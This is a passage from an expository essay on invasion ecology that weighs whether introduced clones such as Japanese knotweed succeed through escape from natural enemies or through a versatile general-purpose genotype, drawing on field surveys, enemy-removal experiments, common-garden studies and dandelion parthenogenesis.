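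The Chinese survey helps here even though it covers the wrong country, because China has knotweed with eight sets of chromosomes. When Irimia and colleagues repeated their analysis of growth and leaf traits using only those plants, they got similar results. The other study sampled the right country, but its plants had the wrong number of chromosomes. Since both studies found a difference in the same direction and their weaknesses differ, it is reasonable to conclude that knotweed suffers less damage abroad.

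One of knotweed's old enemies, the Japanese beetle, reached North America by accident around 1916 and is now common along the entire American route that Irimia and colleagues surveyed. They cite a study in which the beetle removed 40% of knotweed's leaf area in Japan but only 6.5% in North America. The arrival of an old enemy evidently does not always restore the old level of damage. The beetle eats many kinds of plants and may have other food it prefers in America, or American knotweed may be better defended. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

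### Surveys of many species

Knotweed is one species that people chose to study because it is such a successful weed. Broader surveys show whether its experience is typical.

Two studies from 2003 made enemy loss a central topic in invasion biology. Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, used databases to compare the diseases recorded on 473 European plant species in Europe and in the United States, where the plants now grow wild. According to Torchin and Mitchell (2004), wild species had on average 90% fewer species of rust, smut and powdery mildew in the United States. For crops the reduction was 64%, perhaps because farmers move more plant material and grow crops densely over large areas.

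For viruses it was only 24%. Torchin and Mitchell suggest that these fungi infect a narrower range of hosts than viruses do. If so, the plants mainly escaped specialist pathogens.

The other founding study, led by Mark Torchin, did the same for animals as different as snails, crabs, fish and toads. On average, each species had 16 parasite species in its native range, mostly worms, and brought only three of these to its new range. The animals also picked up new parasites there, but only about a quarter as many as they had lost. A smaller share of individuals were infected in the new range, mainly because there were fewer parasite species to infect them.

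Torchin and Mitchell give several reasons why introduced species lose parasites. The founders are often few, so by chance they may carry only some of the parasites found in their native range, and some travel at a life stage that is usually uninfected. A parasite that needs two or three host species in succession dies out if the new range lacks one of them. Many parasites also need a minimum density of hosts, because each infection has to cause at least one more before it ends. A small founding population may stay below that density long enough to lose parasites it brought with it.

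This filtering is extreme when a single plant founds a clone, because any enemies not on or in that plant have to arrive later by another route. Introduction through a single plant therefore makes the clone uniform and also tends to rid it of enemies, so uniformity and good health may occur together in the introduced range without either causing the other.

In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) directly measured leaf damage, which species lists do not capture, on 16 European herbs that also grow in Australia. They chose plants by random compass direction at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia. Zoe Xirocostas alone made all 11,600 estimates, judging by eye how much of a leaf was missing or damaged. Checks against digital images put the estimates within one percentage point.

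Plants in Europe had 6.55 times as much damage as plants of the same species in Australia (95% confidence interval about 3 to 14). All 16 species had more damage in Europe, though the difference was statistically significant for only half of them. The survey excluded species under biological control in Australia, because deliberately imported enemies would have hidden the effect.

The result is impressive partly because the researchers did not select only famous weeds. An Australian weed register lists just six of the 16 plants as invasive, which fits Colautti and colleagues' point that harmless introduced species also lose enemies.

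### Comparing newcomers with their neighbours

These surveys compare one species in two places. But a plant in a new country competes with the plants around it, so it may matter more whether it suffers less from enemies than they do. Colautti and colleagues found much weaker support for enemy release in studies that compared introduced species with native ones in the same place. The introduced species suffered less in only four of 13 studies, and they suffered more in four others. A plant can lose most of its old enemies and still have as many as its neighbours, particularly if it had unusually many at home or if local insects start feeding on it.

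Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants*, have since made this comparison on a far larger scale. They recorded damage on 2,752 species in 15 botanical gardens from Switzerland to Norway. Native and foreign plants grow close together in these gardens. Chewing insects and other leaf-eaters damaged foreign species less than native ones overall. The evidence was strong in four gardens and weaker in another four, and no garden showed the reverse. Leaving out foreign plants from elsewhere in Europe made little difference.

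The gardens also allowed a test of whether escaping herbivores helps a plant to spread, because only some of the foreign species had naturalised, meaning that they had formed self-sustaining wild populations in the country concerned. Species that had never naturalised had clearly less damage than native plants, while the evidence that naturalised species also had less was weak. If low damage were the key to success, the naturalised species should have had the least. Many foreign plants evidently escape herbivores and still fail to establish in the wild.

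Gardens are an unusual place to survey enemies because they may hold only one or two plants of a species, which gives a specialist insect little to live on and a disease nowhere to spread. Knotweed on a riverbank, with thousands of identical stems, offers an enemy far more food. Ivison and colleagues also analysed only chewing damage, so their results don't cover pathogens.

People can also reverse the usual pattern by releasing a plant's enemies. *A Comparison of Herbivore Damage on Three Invasive Plants* (Williams and Sahli, 2016) compares invasive plants in the United States with native relatives. One of the invaders, mile-a-minute weed, had more leaf damage than its native relative, most likely because of a weevil released to control it.

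### What a list of enemies can miss

The founding surveys relied on published records, and researchers may have searched one range more thoroughly than the other. Colautti and colleagues examined 26 studies of parasites in rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, all of which people have carried around the world, and only five covered the introduced ranges. The lower number of parasites recorded there could therefore be partly due to less research. Mitchell and Power's broad result held after correcting for the size of each plant's range, and later work on some of the same plants also corrected for how often scientists had written about each species.

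The list for the native range may also be too long. A plant that grows from Portugal to Russia may have 20 diseases across that area but only six in the valley where the introduced plants came from. Those plants could have escaped at most six diseases, so a comparison with all 20 greatly exaggerates their escape. This problem is acute for clones, because the founder came from one spot. The fairest baseline for European knotweed would be the enemies of knotweed around Nagasaki, where genetic and historical evidence places its origin.

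Lists of enemy species can also underestimate an escape. Bladder campion, a European wildflower, has a fungal disease that sterilises its flowers. The fungus occurs in both Europe and North America, so a list would show no loss. But Torchin and Mitchell cite a survey that found the fungus in 36% of native populations and only 8% of introduced ones.

The same kind of enemy can do more harm in one range than in another. *Impotent pathogens and invasive success* describes experiments on black cherry, an American tree that has invaded Europe, and *Pythium*, a group of soil organisms that rot roots. *Pythium* from American soil caused at least 151% more root rot and killed at least 64% more seedlings than *Pythium* from European soil. Recording only that *Pythium* was present in both places would not have revealed this difference.

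### Do enemies catch up?

If an introduced clone is healthy because its enemies are missing, its safety depends on how long they remain absent. Ecologists disagree about how long that is, partly because they measure different things over different periods.

The best evidence for gradual accumulation comes from Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*. They determined when 124 of Mitchell and Power's plants had reached North America. Plants that had arrived about 400 years ago had six times as many recorded fungal and viral pathogens as those that had arrived about 40 years ago, a doubling roughly every 140 years. The trend showed no sign of levelling off, yet even the oldest arrivals still had 60% fewer pathogens than in Europe. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that catching up may take roughly a thousand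 years.

Range size and agricultural use mattered as well as time. Plants with the largest American ranges had 21 times as many pathogens as those with the smallest, and plants with a history of agricultural use had over five times as many as the rest. A plant's height, leaf type and tolerance of poor soil were poor predictors of how many pathogens it had gained. Accumulation seems to depend mostly on how often the plant comes into contact with potential enemies. A clone that spreads across a continent will meet more of them than one that stays in a few gardens, so its spread gradually reduces the advantage it gained by escaping its original enemies.

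This study compared plants that arrived at different times rather than following any one plant for 400 years. Early settlers may have shipped plants with more soil and disease than modern importers do. If so, some of the extra pathogens on old arrivals came with the plants, and the trend overstates how fast new enemies accumulate.

Other work suggests a much faster loss of protection. Xirocostas and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which plants introduced less than 50 years ago had escaped their enemies more than plants introduced 50 to 200 years ago, which were damaged about as much as in their native range. Ivison and colleagues cite an invasive seaweed that at first benefited from a lack of enemies. Within a decade, a common local fish was eating it heavily. They also cite a study of Himalayan balsam in which older introduced populations had about as much damage as native ones.

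Xirocostas and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between time since arrival and how much less damage their 16 species had in Australia than in Europe. They cite an earlier study of 35 species that also found no effect of time. Their test is weaker than it looks, because all 16 species had been in Australia for between about 120 and 220 years. If most of the increase in damage happens in the first 50 years, they would have missed it. They do show that large differences can remain after more than a century, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage usually returns to its old level within 200 years.

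The data from botanical gardens give less support than Ivison and colleagues imply to their suggestion that escape from herbivores may be temporary. They base it on the finding that naturalised plants, which have probably been around for longer, did not have clearly less damage than native ones. But they found no clear difference when they compared naturalised with non-naturalised plants directly, and they did not use arrival dates. Three other studies they cite found less damage on the more successful foreign plants, the opposite of what they would expect if success brought enemies.

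Much of the conflict disappears if the number of enemy species and the total damage they do increase at different rates. A plant may gain a new rust every few decades without losing noticeably more leaf, because each new species is rare or does little harm. A single abundant local herbivore, though, can raise the damage within a few years while adding little to the number of species. Neither seems to have happened to knotweed on a large scale. Its leaves were still nearly untouched when Irimia and colleagues surveyed it, about 170 years after it arrived in Europe.

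Average damage may be a poor guide to the future danger a clone faces. Each new pathogen species could be one that the shared genotype cannot resist, so a slow rise in the number of enemies could increase the risk of a sudden epidemic even while the plants look healthy.

Specialists are the main worry, and their absence may not last. Torchin and Mitchell describe research on plant-eating insects and their parasitoids, insects whose larvae grow inside a host and kill it. Introduced populations had a higher share of generalist parasitoids than native populations, but they gained new specialists as fast as new generalists.

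### From enemy loss to enemy release

The surveys leave little doubt about enemy loss, but they are much weaker evidence of release. They provide only partial data on one term in the formula for release, R, the abundance of each enemy, and very little on another, how much each enemy reduces population growth. As of 2004, Torchin and Mitchell, who proposed the formula, knew of no study that had measured every term in it.

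Knotweed may have lost a smaller percentage of its leaf area abroad because it grew larger there, rather than growing larger because it lost less. Percentage leaf loss in Europe was 21% of the Chinese level, but biomass was 5.74 times as high. If leaf area rises in proportion to biomass, herbivores ate about 0.21 × 5.74 = 1.2 times as much leaf per square metre in Europe as in China. For the United States the figure is 0.24 × 4.00, or just under 1. Herbivores could therefore have eaten about the same total amount in all three places, and better soil could have made the plants larger abroad.

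This calculation is rough, because leaf area may not increase in proportion to the stem volume that Irimia and colleagues measured. It also does not explain why so few of the plants abroad had lesions. Still, it shows that finding bigger plants with less damage is not enough to establish enemy release.

Mitchell and Power found that plants that had escaped more of their pathogens were more widely listed as harmful weeds in the United States. This links enemy loss to a rough measure of success, which a simple comparison of two ranges does not, but it is still only a correlation. Torchin's team found a similar correlation in the European green crab. In Europe, populations with more of the parasites that castrate crabs had smaller crabs and less total biomass. Introduced populations had none of these parasites, and had larger crabs and more biomass. Latitude, environmental quality and signs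 of predation did not explain the pattern.

Colautti and colleagues distinguish two ways a species might benefit from losing an enemy. If the enemy was holding the population down, the species benefits at once. If the species was already well defended, it benefits only when it can redirect resources from defence to growth. A clone has little scope to evolve this shift, though individual plants may still adjust how much they put into defence.

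European beachgrass, a dune plant that spreads by underground stems, shows why enemy release should not be inferred from species counts. It has 33% fewer species of harmful root fungi and 90% fewer species of harmful root nematodes (tiny worms) in California than in the Netherlands, which is a large difference by the standards of most surveys. But researchers who sterilised the soil to remove the remaining enemies found no evidence that the loss had improved the plant's germination, survival or growth.

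Researchers used pesticides to protect soapbush, a tropical American shrub, from insects and fungi in Costa Rica, where it is native, and in Hawaii, where it is invasive. Protection improved growth and survival only in the shade of Costa Rican forest. In Costa Rica the shrub grows mainly in the open, while in Hawaii it also invades shaded forest. Its enemies therefore seem to keep it out of shaded forest in its native range, an effect that counting the insects on its leaves would not have shown.

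## Experiments on why introduced clones succeed

Surveys have found that most introduced plants lose enemies, but they can't establish whether that is why the plants spread. Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers can remove enemies and measure how much better the plants grow. The results so far suggest that enemy release occurs in some species and is weak or absent in many others. Few of these experiments used clones. For knotweed, researchers have mostly tested a rival explanation, that its unusually versatile genotype would do well almost anywhere.

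### The ideal test

The best experiments use cages or pesticides to remove a species' enemies in both its native and introduced ranges, then compare how much more the plants grow without enemies in each range. Suppose that plants exposed to enemies weigh 40 grams at home and 90 grams abroad, while protected plants weigh 60 grams at home and 95 grams abroad. Enemies reduce the plants' weight by 20 grams at home and 5 grams abroad, so escaping enemies accounts for 15 grams of the 50-gram advantage. The other 35 grams remain even without enemies in either range, so they must come from something else, such as better soil.

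In general, if G is the growth of protected plants and E is the growth that enemies take away,

advantage abroad = (G abroad − G at home) + (E at home − E abroad)

The difference in E is enemy release. It plays the same role as R in the earlier formula, but researchers don't have to count the enemies or estimate the harm each one does, because removing them all shows the total harm. A survey covers only exposed plants, so it cannot separate the two parts of the advantage. Clones suit this design well because researchers can plant one genotype on both continents, which largely rules out inherited differences.

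The soapbush experiment in Costa Rica and Hawaii followed this design and found enemy release, but only in the shade. The gall wasp *Neuroterus saltatorius* is more abundant in its introduced range and parasitoids attack it less there, which is consistent with enemy release. However, when ecologists reduced parasitoid attack in both ranges, the wasps still survived better in the introduced one, and this difference contributed more to their success than the loss of parasitoids did.

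Researchers manipulated specialist enemies and soil disturbance in the native and introduced ranges of houndstongue, an invasive plant, then used the results to model population growth. Escape from specialists contributed little, and disturbance mattered much more because other plants in the introduced range were slower to colonise disturbed ground.

Experiments on enemy release are rare. By September 2011, ecologists had published only about 55 studies comparing enemies or their effects between a species' native and introduced ranges, and most of the evidence was observational. Enemy loss appeared in 79% of the observational studies, whereas 57% of the experiments on plants supported enemy release. Almost all the experiments were on land plants.

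Researchers can also test the effect of removing enemies only in a species' native range. The harm those enemies do there limits how much the species can gain by escaping them. Across 170 such studies, the average benefit of removing enemies was 0.73 standard deviations, conventionally a moderate to large effect. The average was only 0.38 for land plants (the lowest of any group), 0.67 for freshwater invertebrates, and 1.17 for freshwater plants.

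On these averages, water hyacinth would gain more from leaving its enemies behind than knotweed or dandelions would, and the marbled crayfish would fall in between. However, the averages cover native species whether or not they have become invasive elsewhere. They also mainly reflect animals that eat these species, and include pathogens only in some of the work on land plants. The 170 studies exclude farms, where the case against uniformity is strongest. Among land plants, specialist invertebrates did more harm than generalists, which fits the idea that escaping specialists helps most.

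Common ragweed shows that a plant can lose enemies without gaining much. It left many of its enemies behind when it reached Europe. But in an experiment in its native North America, keeping enemies away reduced leaf damage without increasing growth or reproduction. Soil disturbance and crowding by other ragweed plants affected it more.

### Spraying invasive, harmless and native plants

A cheaper experiment removes enemies only in the introduced range and compares how introduced species and their native neighbours respond. If invasive plants already suffer little from enemies, pesticide should help them less than it helps native plants.

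In *Little evidence for release from herbivores as a driver of plant invasiveness*, Dawson, Bottini and colleagues (2014) tested this in a field in Bern, Switzerland. They grew seven invasive species, eight introduced species that had not become invasive, and 14 natives. As in the botanical gardens, the non-invasive introduced species help to test whether release makes a plant invasive. The team put insecticide in the soil and on the leaves of half the plants, scattered slug pellets around them, and fertilised some plants in each group. The treatment lasted ten weeks.

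Pesticide increased the average plant's dry weight by 1.1 grams (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.0). This gain did not differ clearly among the three groups, with or without fertiliser. Without fertiliser, invasive plants averaged 25.4 grams and natives 14.6, so protection from herbivores could account for very little of the gap. Fertiliser added 11 to 23 grams, depending on the group.

On unsprayed plants, herbivores had damaged 20% of leaves on native species, 13% on invasive species and 7% on introduced species that were not invasive. Invasive plants had significantly less damage than natives, but the difference disappeared once Dawson and colleagues allowed for plant size, because bigger plants had a smaller share of their leaves damaged. The same problem makes the knotweed surveys hard to interpret. The adjustment could hide some real release, since a plant that escapes herbivores may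 grow larger. The plants' weights avoid this difficulty, and they also showed no special advantage for invasive plants.

The experiment is a much weaker test of escape from specialists. All eight aphid species on the plants were generalists, and the slugs and snails also eat many kinds of plants. If an invasive species had left a devastating beetle behind on another continent, neither the sprayed nor the unsprayed plants in Bern would have been exposed to it, so the experiment could not have detected the benefit of escaping it. The experiment also did not target fungal diseases. Slugs ate some plants completely before the spraying began, so the analysis left out some of the heaviest damage.

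Other studies had similar results. Dawson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of enemy-removal experiments, which found no consistent difference in how much invasive and native species benefited. They also cite a North American study in which introduced plants had less damage and infection than natives but survived no better. *No release for the wicked* describes three years of data on 61 species in common gardens, where insects damaged the invasive species most.

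### Plants that feed many herbivores and still win

If introduced plants can dominate while herbivores feed on them heavily, they don't need to escape those herbivores to succeed. Allen, Waller and colleagues tested this in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (2021), using 160 small grassland communities in New Zealand. Each was a 125-litre pot holding eight plants chosen from 19 native and 20 introduced species. The team covered every pot with a mesh cage and established herbivores in half of them. Twenty herbivore species ended up in the experiment, including leaf-chewers, sap-suckers and root-feeders.

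Herbivores were more likely to feed on introduced plants than on native plants they could also eat, and the average herbivore species reached 72% more biomass on the introduced plants. Introduced plants produced 31% less biomass in pots with herbivores than in pots without them, while herbivores had no measurable effect on the biomass of native plants. Yet introduced plants made up more of the total biomass than their share of the seedlings would predict, with or without herbivores.

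Allen and colleagues attribute this dominance mainly to fast growth. Without herbivores, introduced plants averaged 5.7 times the biomass of natives, and with herbivores they averaged 3.8 times, although plants varied so much that neither difference was statistically significant. On these averages, herbivores reduced the ratio by about a third, but introduced plants were still much larger than natives.

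Leaf damage would have been a poor measure of this harm. Herbivores removed an average of only 4.3% of leaf tissue, and the loss in biomass came largely from the roots, where a native beetle grub was probably feeding. Much of the evidence for enemy loss in knotweed comes from measurements of leaf damage, which would miss harm to the roots.

The study has the same main limitation as the one in Bern. None of the herbivores fed on only one plant species, and the plants had already left many of their specialists overseas. Their fast growth might partly depend on that escape. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people have released insects to control several of the same species, with mixed success. The results therefore count against the idea that introduced plants succeed because local generalists ignore them, but they provide little evidence about the enemies most likely to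 threaten a clone.

### Enemies in the soil

Soil fungi, bacteria and nematodes are harder to remove selectively. Researchers can sterilise soil and compare plants grown in it with plants in live soil, as they did with European beachgrass. Sterilising also kills organisms that help plants, such as the fungi that supply roots with nutrients. If a plant grows equally well in both soils, the live soil may contain no important enemies, or the effects of enemies and helpers may cancel out.

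A different method compares how well a plant does in "home" soil, where the same species has been growing, and in "away" soil from under other species. Home soil should contain more of the organisms that specialise on the plant. Allen and colleagues cite several meta-analyses suggesting that, relative to away soil, introduced plants do better in home soil than natives do. That would mean established introduced plants benefit more, on balance, from their own soil organisms than natives do.

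In their own experiment, the choice of soil did not affect how much herbivores ate. Communities with more introduced species had less root biomass in home soil, a possible sign of harm below ground. The trend in away soil was weaker and could have been chance. This was a pattern across whole pots of mixed species, so it does not show which plants suffered or why.

Home soil matters particularly for a clone. A large knotweed stand keeps the same genotype in the same ground for decades, which gives any soil organism that can exploit it time to multiply. Experiments that last one or two seasons could easily miss this buildup.

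### The general-purpose genotype

A clone may succeed because it has a very good genotype. The botanist Herbert Baker suggested that an "ideal weed" would have a general-purpose genotype, one that does well across many environments. Such a plant would rely on plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop differently in different conditions. For example, it might grow large, thin leaves in shade and small, thick ones in full sun.

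This explanation suits clones especially well. A clone passes on its whole combination of genes, whereas sexual reproduction breaks up even an excellent combination, and many of the seedlings are worse. Clones that can grow only in special conditions stay local or die out, so the ones that spread across continents should tend to be versatile even if most clones aren't. Results from the three European gardens described earlier gave some support to this view.

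*An ideal weed* (2015) reports that some genotypes of *Polygonum cespitosum*, an invasive relative of knotweed, produced very many offspring in sun, shade, moist soil and dry soil. Populations that contained these genotypes had consistently higher fitness. Plants in the introduced range had recently evolved to cope better with sunny and dry conditions without doing worse in shade.

This shows that general-purpose genotypes exist and can help an introduced species. But *P. cespitosum* populations contained several genotypes, so natural selection could favour the versatile ones. When a single plant founds a clone, there is only one genotype at the start, so the founder has to be versatile already, either by luck or because collectors and gardeners favoured hardy plants.

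A genotype's versatility also cannot explain its spread if the spread is the only evidence that it is versatile. Researchers need to compare it with other genotypes under the same conditions, ideally including introduced clones that failed. Few of those survive; the Chiswick knotweed, for example, has been lost.

### Knotweed from four regions in shared gardens

The largest comparison of this kind is by Wang and colleagues (2025), in *General-purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion*. They grew Japanese knotweed from 128 populations in two gardens in China, one in Shanghai and the other in Xishuangbanna, in the warmer and wetter south. Fifty of the populations came from China, five from Japan, 46 from Europe and 27 from North America.

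The five Japanese populations came from around Nagasaki, the probable source of the introduced plants. If European knotweed differs in a trait from Chinese but not from Japanese knotweed, its ancestor probably had the trait before leaving Japan. If it differs from both, the trait may have evolved after the plant arrived in Europe.

Introduced plants differed from Chinese plants in almost every trait but closely resembled Japanese ones. Chinese plants were taller, while Japanese and introduced plants produced more ramets. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Study Reveals Why Japanese Knotweed Is Highly Invasive* (2025), plants from all four regions had nearly the same aboveground biomass in both gardens.

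In the field survey, European stands had almost six times the biomass of Chinese ones. If most of that gap were inherited, European plants should also have been much larger in the gardens, but they weren't. The gap therefore probably comes mainly from conditions in Europe, which could include fewer enemies, better soil or more light. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers grew each plant separately in a fertilised 20-litre pot. A plant that makes many ramets may gain more on an open riverbank, where its rhizomes have room to spread.

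Wang and colleagues also found one sign of change since the introduction. The number of ramets differed more between the two gardens in introduced plants than in Japanese plants, though stem thickness differed less. The team interprets this as the evolution of greater plasticity in cloning. Japanese plants were already highly clonal, and only the plasticity was greater in the introduced ones. The results therefore do not support the claim that introduced plants had gained the ability to reproduce faster by cloning, which appeared in a news item in New Phytologist, the journal that published the study.

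Even the evidence for evolved plasticity is uncertain. European knotweed probably descends from one plant, which may have been more plastic than the average plant around Nagasaki. Five populations are too few to show how much Japanese plants vary. Lasting epigenetic changes could also explain the plasticity. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to find the founding genotype, or a very close relative, still growing in Japan.

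In an earlier experiment, *Clonal plasticity and trait stability facilitate knotweed invasion in Europe*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2024) grew ten Chinese and ten European populations in Shanghai and in Kaifeng, further north. All the plants had eight sets of chromosomes, so chromosome number could not explain the differences. After two seasons, the European plants were shorter, but they had 49% more tall ramets than the Chinese plants in Shanghai, 325% more in Kaifeng, and more than ten times as many short ones in both places. The later study suggests that much of this difference already existed between Japan and China, although without Japanese plants in the comparison it looks like rapid evolution towards cloning.

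Cao and colleagues also found that European plants varied less in total dry weight between the two gardens than Chinese plants did, and they compare such a plant to a jack-of-all-trades. This is weaker evidence of versatility than it sounds, because the European plants were lighter than the Chinese ones in Shanghai, where knotweed grew best, and no heavier in Kaifeng. Their weight varied less because they gained less from good conditions.

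### Did introduced knotweed drop its defences?

The loss of enemies may lead to a shift from defence to growth, which ecologists call "evolution of increased competitive ability". This shift should be difficult for knotweed because it is a clone.

*Cross-continental variation of herbivore resistance in a global plant invader* used the same 128 populations to test whether introduced plants had weaker defences. The researchers left the plants unsprayed, estimated how much leaf beetles and caterpillars ate, and measured leaf thickness, toughness and chemistry. The defences were not weaker. Introduced plants had thicker leaves than Chinese plants in both gardens and, in Shanghai, more flavonoids, compounds that can deter insects. As noted earlier, they resembled Japanese plants.

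Damage depended heavily on the garden. Beetles ate three times as much leaf area in Xishuangbanna as in Shanghai, and caterpillars ate 19 times as much. In Xishuangbanna, beetles preferred Chinese plants to introduced ones, while caterpillars ate more of the European plants than of the Chinese ones. In Shanghai, caterpillars preferred Chinese plants. A genotype can therefore resist one insect well and another poorly, and results from a single garden could have been misleading.

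Measurements of defence can conflict. In Shanghai, this study found that Chinese plants had tougher leaves than European ones, but Cao and colleagues, who used older plants from fewer populations, found the reverse there. Both studies found thicker leaves on European plants, so that result is more reliable.

Among native plants, leaf traits tended to match the climate where the plants were collected. Ten of the 12 relationships tested were statistically significant, compared with only three for introduced plants. This is the most telling result for the general-purpose genotype, because we would expect it if knotweed in Asia consists of many locally adapted genotypes and introduced knotweed mostly consists of one genotype growing everywhere. It shows that the introduced plants manage without much local adaptation, though not that their genotype is better than others.

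Although these gardens were in the plant's native range, they show little about how the European clone would cope with its old enemies. More than 180 natural enemies attack knotweed in Asia, including several damaging specialists, but the insects that did most of the damage in the gardens were not knotweed specialists. The researchers also treated the rhizomes with fungicide before planting and did not measure disease. The European plants' good performance therefore does not show that the clone could withstand enemies adapted to it.

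### Hybrid knotweed outgrows the clone

*Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success* reports an experiment in which hybrids of Japanese knotweed easily outperformed the Japanese knotweed clone found in Europe. If that clone owed its success mainly to an exceptional genotype, it should have been hard to beat. The researchers collected 13 genetically identical samples of Japanese knotweed, ten genotypes of giant knotweed and 27 genotypes of the hybrid between the two species. They planted pieces of rhizome in 500 pots, each already containing five common native plants, and harvested them a year later.

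All three types sprouted about equally often. Where they survived, the hybrids grew about three times as large as either parent and suppressed the native plants more. Hybrids also appear to be spreading faster than their parents in the field. This supports the earlier suggestion that the clone's dominance in Europe was partly due to nurseries and a lack of rivals.

Each pot contained only one knotweed genotype, so the experiment did not test whether a mixed stand does better than a uniform one. The hybrids succeeded as individuals, probably because they combined useful genes from both parents or had the extra vigour common in hybrids. The experiment also did not remove or add enemies, so it cannot show whether hybrids resist them better.

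It does show that the uniform population lacked better gene combinations, a disadvantage of cloning separate from disease. Some of those combinations are now spreading as clones themselves. *Species Identity Drives Geographic Variation in Leaf Traits and Palatability* describes the hybrid as the most genetically diverse knotweed in North America. Researchers there need to identify the hybrid, or they may attribute its abilities to Japanese knotweed.

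### Whether the two explanations compete

Enemy release and the general-purpose genotype are compatible explanations. A versatile genotype could explain how one knotweed plant from Japan came to grow across so much of Europe, but not why so few knotweed plants there showed signs of disease. The absence of enemies could explain the lack of disease, but it would also have benefited every other knotweed genotype brought to Europe, so it does not by itself explain why this one spread so widely.

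Enemy release and plasticity may also reinforce each other. *Cross-continental variation of herbivore resistance in a global plant invader* cites a suggestion from the earlier comparison of French and Japanese knotweed that the plant's success could be a plastic response to having fewer enemies. A highly plastic clone might use the leaf area it no longer loses to enemies to produce extra ramets, while a less plastic plant would gain little. Release would then be necessary for the clone's success but not sufficient.

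A clone that copes with drought, frost and poor soil today will probably cope with similar conditions in a century, because these conditions do not adapt to the most common genotype as parasites do. Tolerance of many climates is therefore poor evidence of lasting resistance to disease, and a clone could have an excellent general-purpose genotype and still depend on the absence of its enemies.

An experiment could separate the effects of genotype and enemy release by growing the European clone beside other Japanese genotypes in both Europe and Japan, with and without protection from insects and disease. If the clone's genotype is the main reason for its success, it should outgrow the others in both places, even when enemies are present. If release is the main reason, all the genotypes should gain much more from protection in Japan than in Europe. If both matter, the clone should grow best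 overall but lose much of its advantage where its old enemies attack it.

The Chinese gardens already contained most of the necessary plants. By protecting half of them from enemies, the researchers could have measured how much enemies harmed each group in China, though the insects there were mostly generalists and a full test would still need a garden in Europe. Import rules make such work difficult. The researchers had to quarantine the foreign rhizomes for a season and could bring in only one from each North American population.

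## Clones living among their native enemies

Most introduced clones have left enemies behind, so their success doesn't show whether a clone could succeed without that advantage. If clones thrive in their native range, among the enemies they evolved with, then a clone doesn't need enemy release to succeed. Researchers have studied this in dandelions, Pando and a New Zealand snail, with differing results.

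### Why dandelion clones reach further north

Many species have both sexual and asexual forms, and the asexual form often has a larger range that extends closer to the poles. Biologists call this pattern geographic parthenogenesis. In common dandelions, for example, sexual and asexual (apomictic) plants grow together in south-central Europe, but only the asexual ones extend into Scandinavia.

One explanation is a natural form of enemy release. A plant that reproduces sexually needs a partner and passes on only half its genes to each seed. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, parasites make sex worthwhile despite these disadvantages, so clones should take over if enemies become scarcer towards the north.

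Verhoeven and Biere (2013), in *Geographic parthenogenesis and plant-enemy interactions in the common dandelion*, tested whether northern dandelions have fewer enemies. They surveyed 18 populations in meadows and pastures between eastern France and southern Sweden. The eight northern populations were entirely apomictic, while the ten southern ones were sexual, apomictic or mixed. At each site they checked 100 plants for rust. At 12 sites they also opened 100 flower heads to look for the larvae of a weevil that specialises on dandelions and can destroy up to 30% of the seeds in a head.

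Weevil infestation averaged 37% in the south and 13% in the north. If the two regions did not differ, a gap this large would appear slightly less than one time in 20 (p = 0.045). Rust infected an average of 26% of southern plants and 7% of northern ones, but sites varied so much that this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Infection rates depend on how well plants resist their enemies as well as on how many enemies are present. Verhoeven and Biere separated the two for soil organisms by exposing the same plants to different soils in a greenhouse. They took soil and seedlings from four northern and four southern sites and grew 15 plants from each site with organisms from each soil, 960 plants in all. Another 240 plants grew in sterile sand. After four weeks the team weighed the shoots and calculated

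effect of a soil = log₂(weight with soil organisms / weight in sterile sand)

A value of −1 would mean the organisms halved the plants' growth. Values ranged from −0.01 to −0.21 in southern soils and from +0.08 to −0.13 in northern soils. The most harmful southern soil reduced growth by about 14%, and the most harmful northern soil by about 9%. Southern soils were more harmful on average (p = 0.051).

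All three differences are in the direction that enemy release predicts, which is more persuasive than any one of them alone. But the evidence is weakest for enemies that can infect some genotypes and not others, which the argument against uniformity requires. Rust infects dandelions in this way, but the rust result was not statistically significant. The weevil result was significant, but nobody knows whether weevils do better on some dandelion genotypes than on others. Plants did not clearly suffer more from the soil organisms of their own site than from those of other sites, so the experiment found no sign that the organisms had adapted to local dandelions.

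Apomicts at some sites also live with many enemies. Verhoeven and Biere found rust on 49% of plants at one Dutch site, although six of the other seven northern sites had none. In one entirely apomictic population in eastern France, 40% of plants had rust and weevil infestation was 34%. The five purely sexual populations averaged 32% for rust and 41% for weevils. Apomictic dandelions can therefore persist under roughly the same attack as sexual ones, at least for a while. This is weak evidence that a single clone could do so, because a dandelion meadow often contains many clones.

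### Other explanations for the northern clones

Even a clear decline in enemies towards the north would not prove that it caused the decline in sex. Northern sites differ from southern ones in climate and history, and most of those in this survey were also at much lower elevations. A better test would compare sexual and apomictic populations within one region. Among the southern populations, those with more apomicts tended to have less rust and fewer weevils, as the theory predicts, but there were too few sites for either trend to be statistically significant.

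Apomicts may be better colonists. The melting ice sheets left large areas of empty land, where a single apomictic seed could found a population without a partner. Hörandl (2023), in *Geographical Parthenogenesis in Alpine and Arctic Plants*, reviewed published cases and found good support for this explanation. Apomicts that need no pollen tended to have larger ranges that extended further towards the poles. In a simulation of an alpine buttercup, apomicts recolonised the formerly glaciated Alps more efficiently than sexual plants, even though they set fewer seeds. Colonising ability could produce the dandelion pattern even if enemies were equally common everywhere.

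The apomicts' extra chromosomes could also be responsible, because polyploid plants (those with more than two sets) are generally more common in cold climates. However, Hörandl found no significant association between polyploidy in apomicts and larger or more northerly ranges. In *Boechera*, a group of rockcresses, apomicts with only two sets of chromosomes extend further into formerly glaciated land than polyploid ones. *Difference in reproductive mode rather than ploidy explains niche differentiation* reports that in an alpine cinquefoil, too, how the plant reproduces matters more than its chromosome number. Extra chromosomes may help some apomicts in the cold, but they are unlikely to explain the general pattern.

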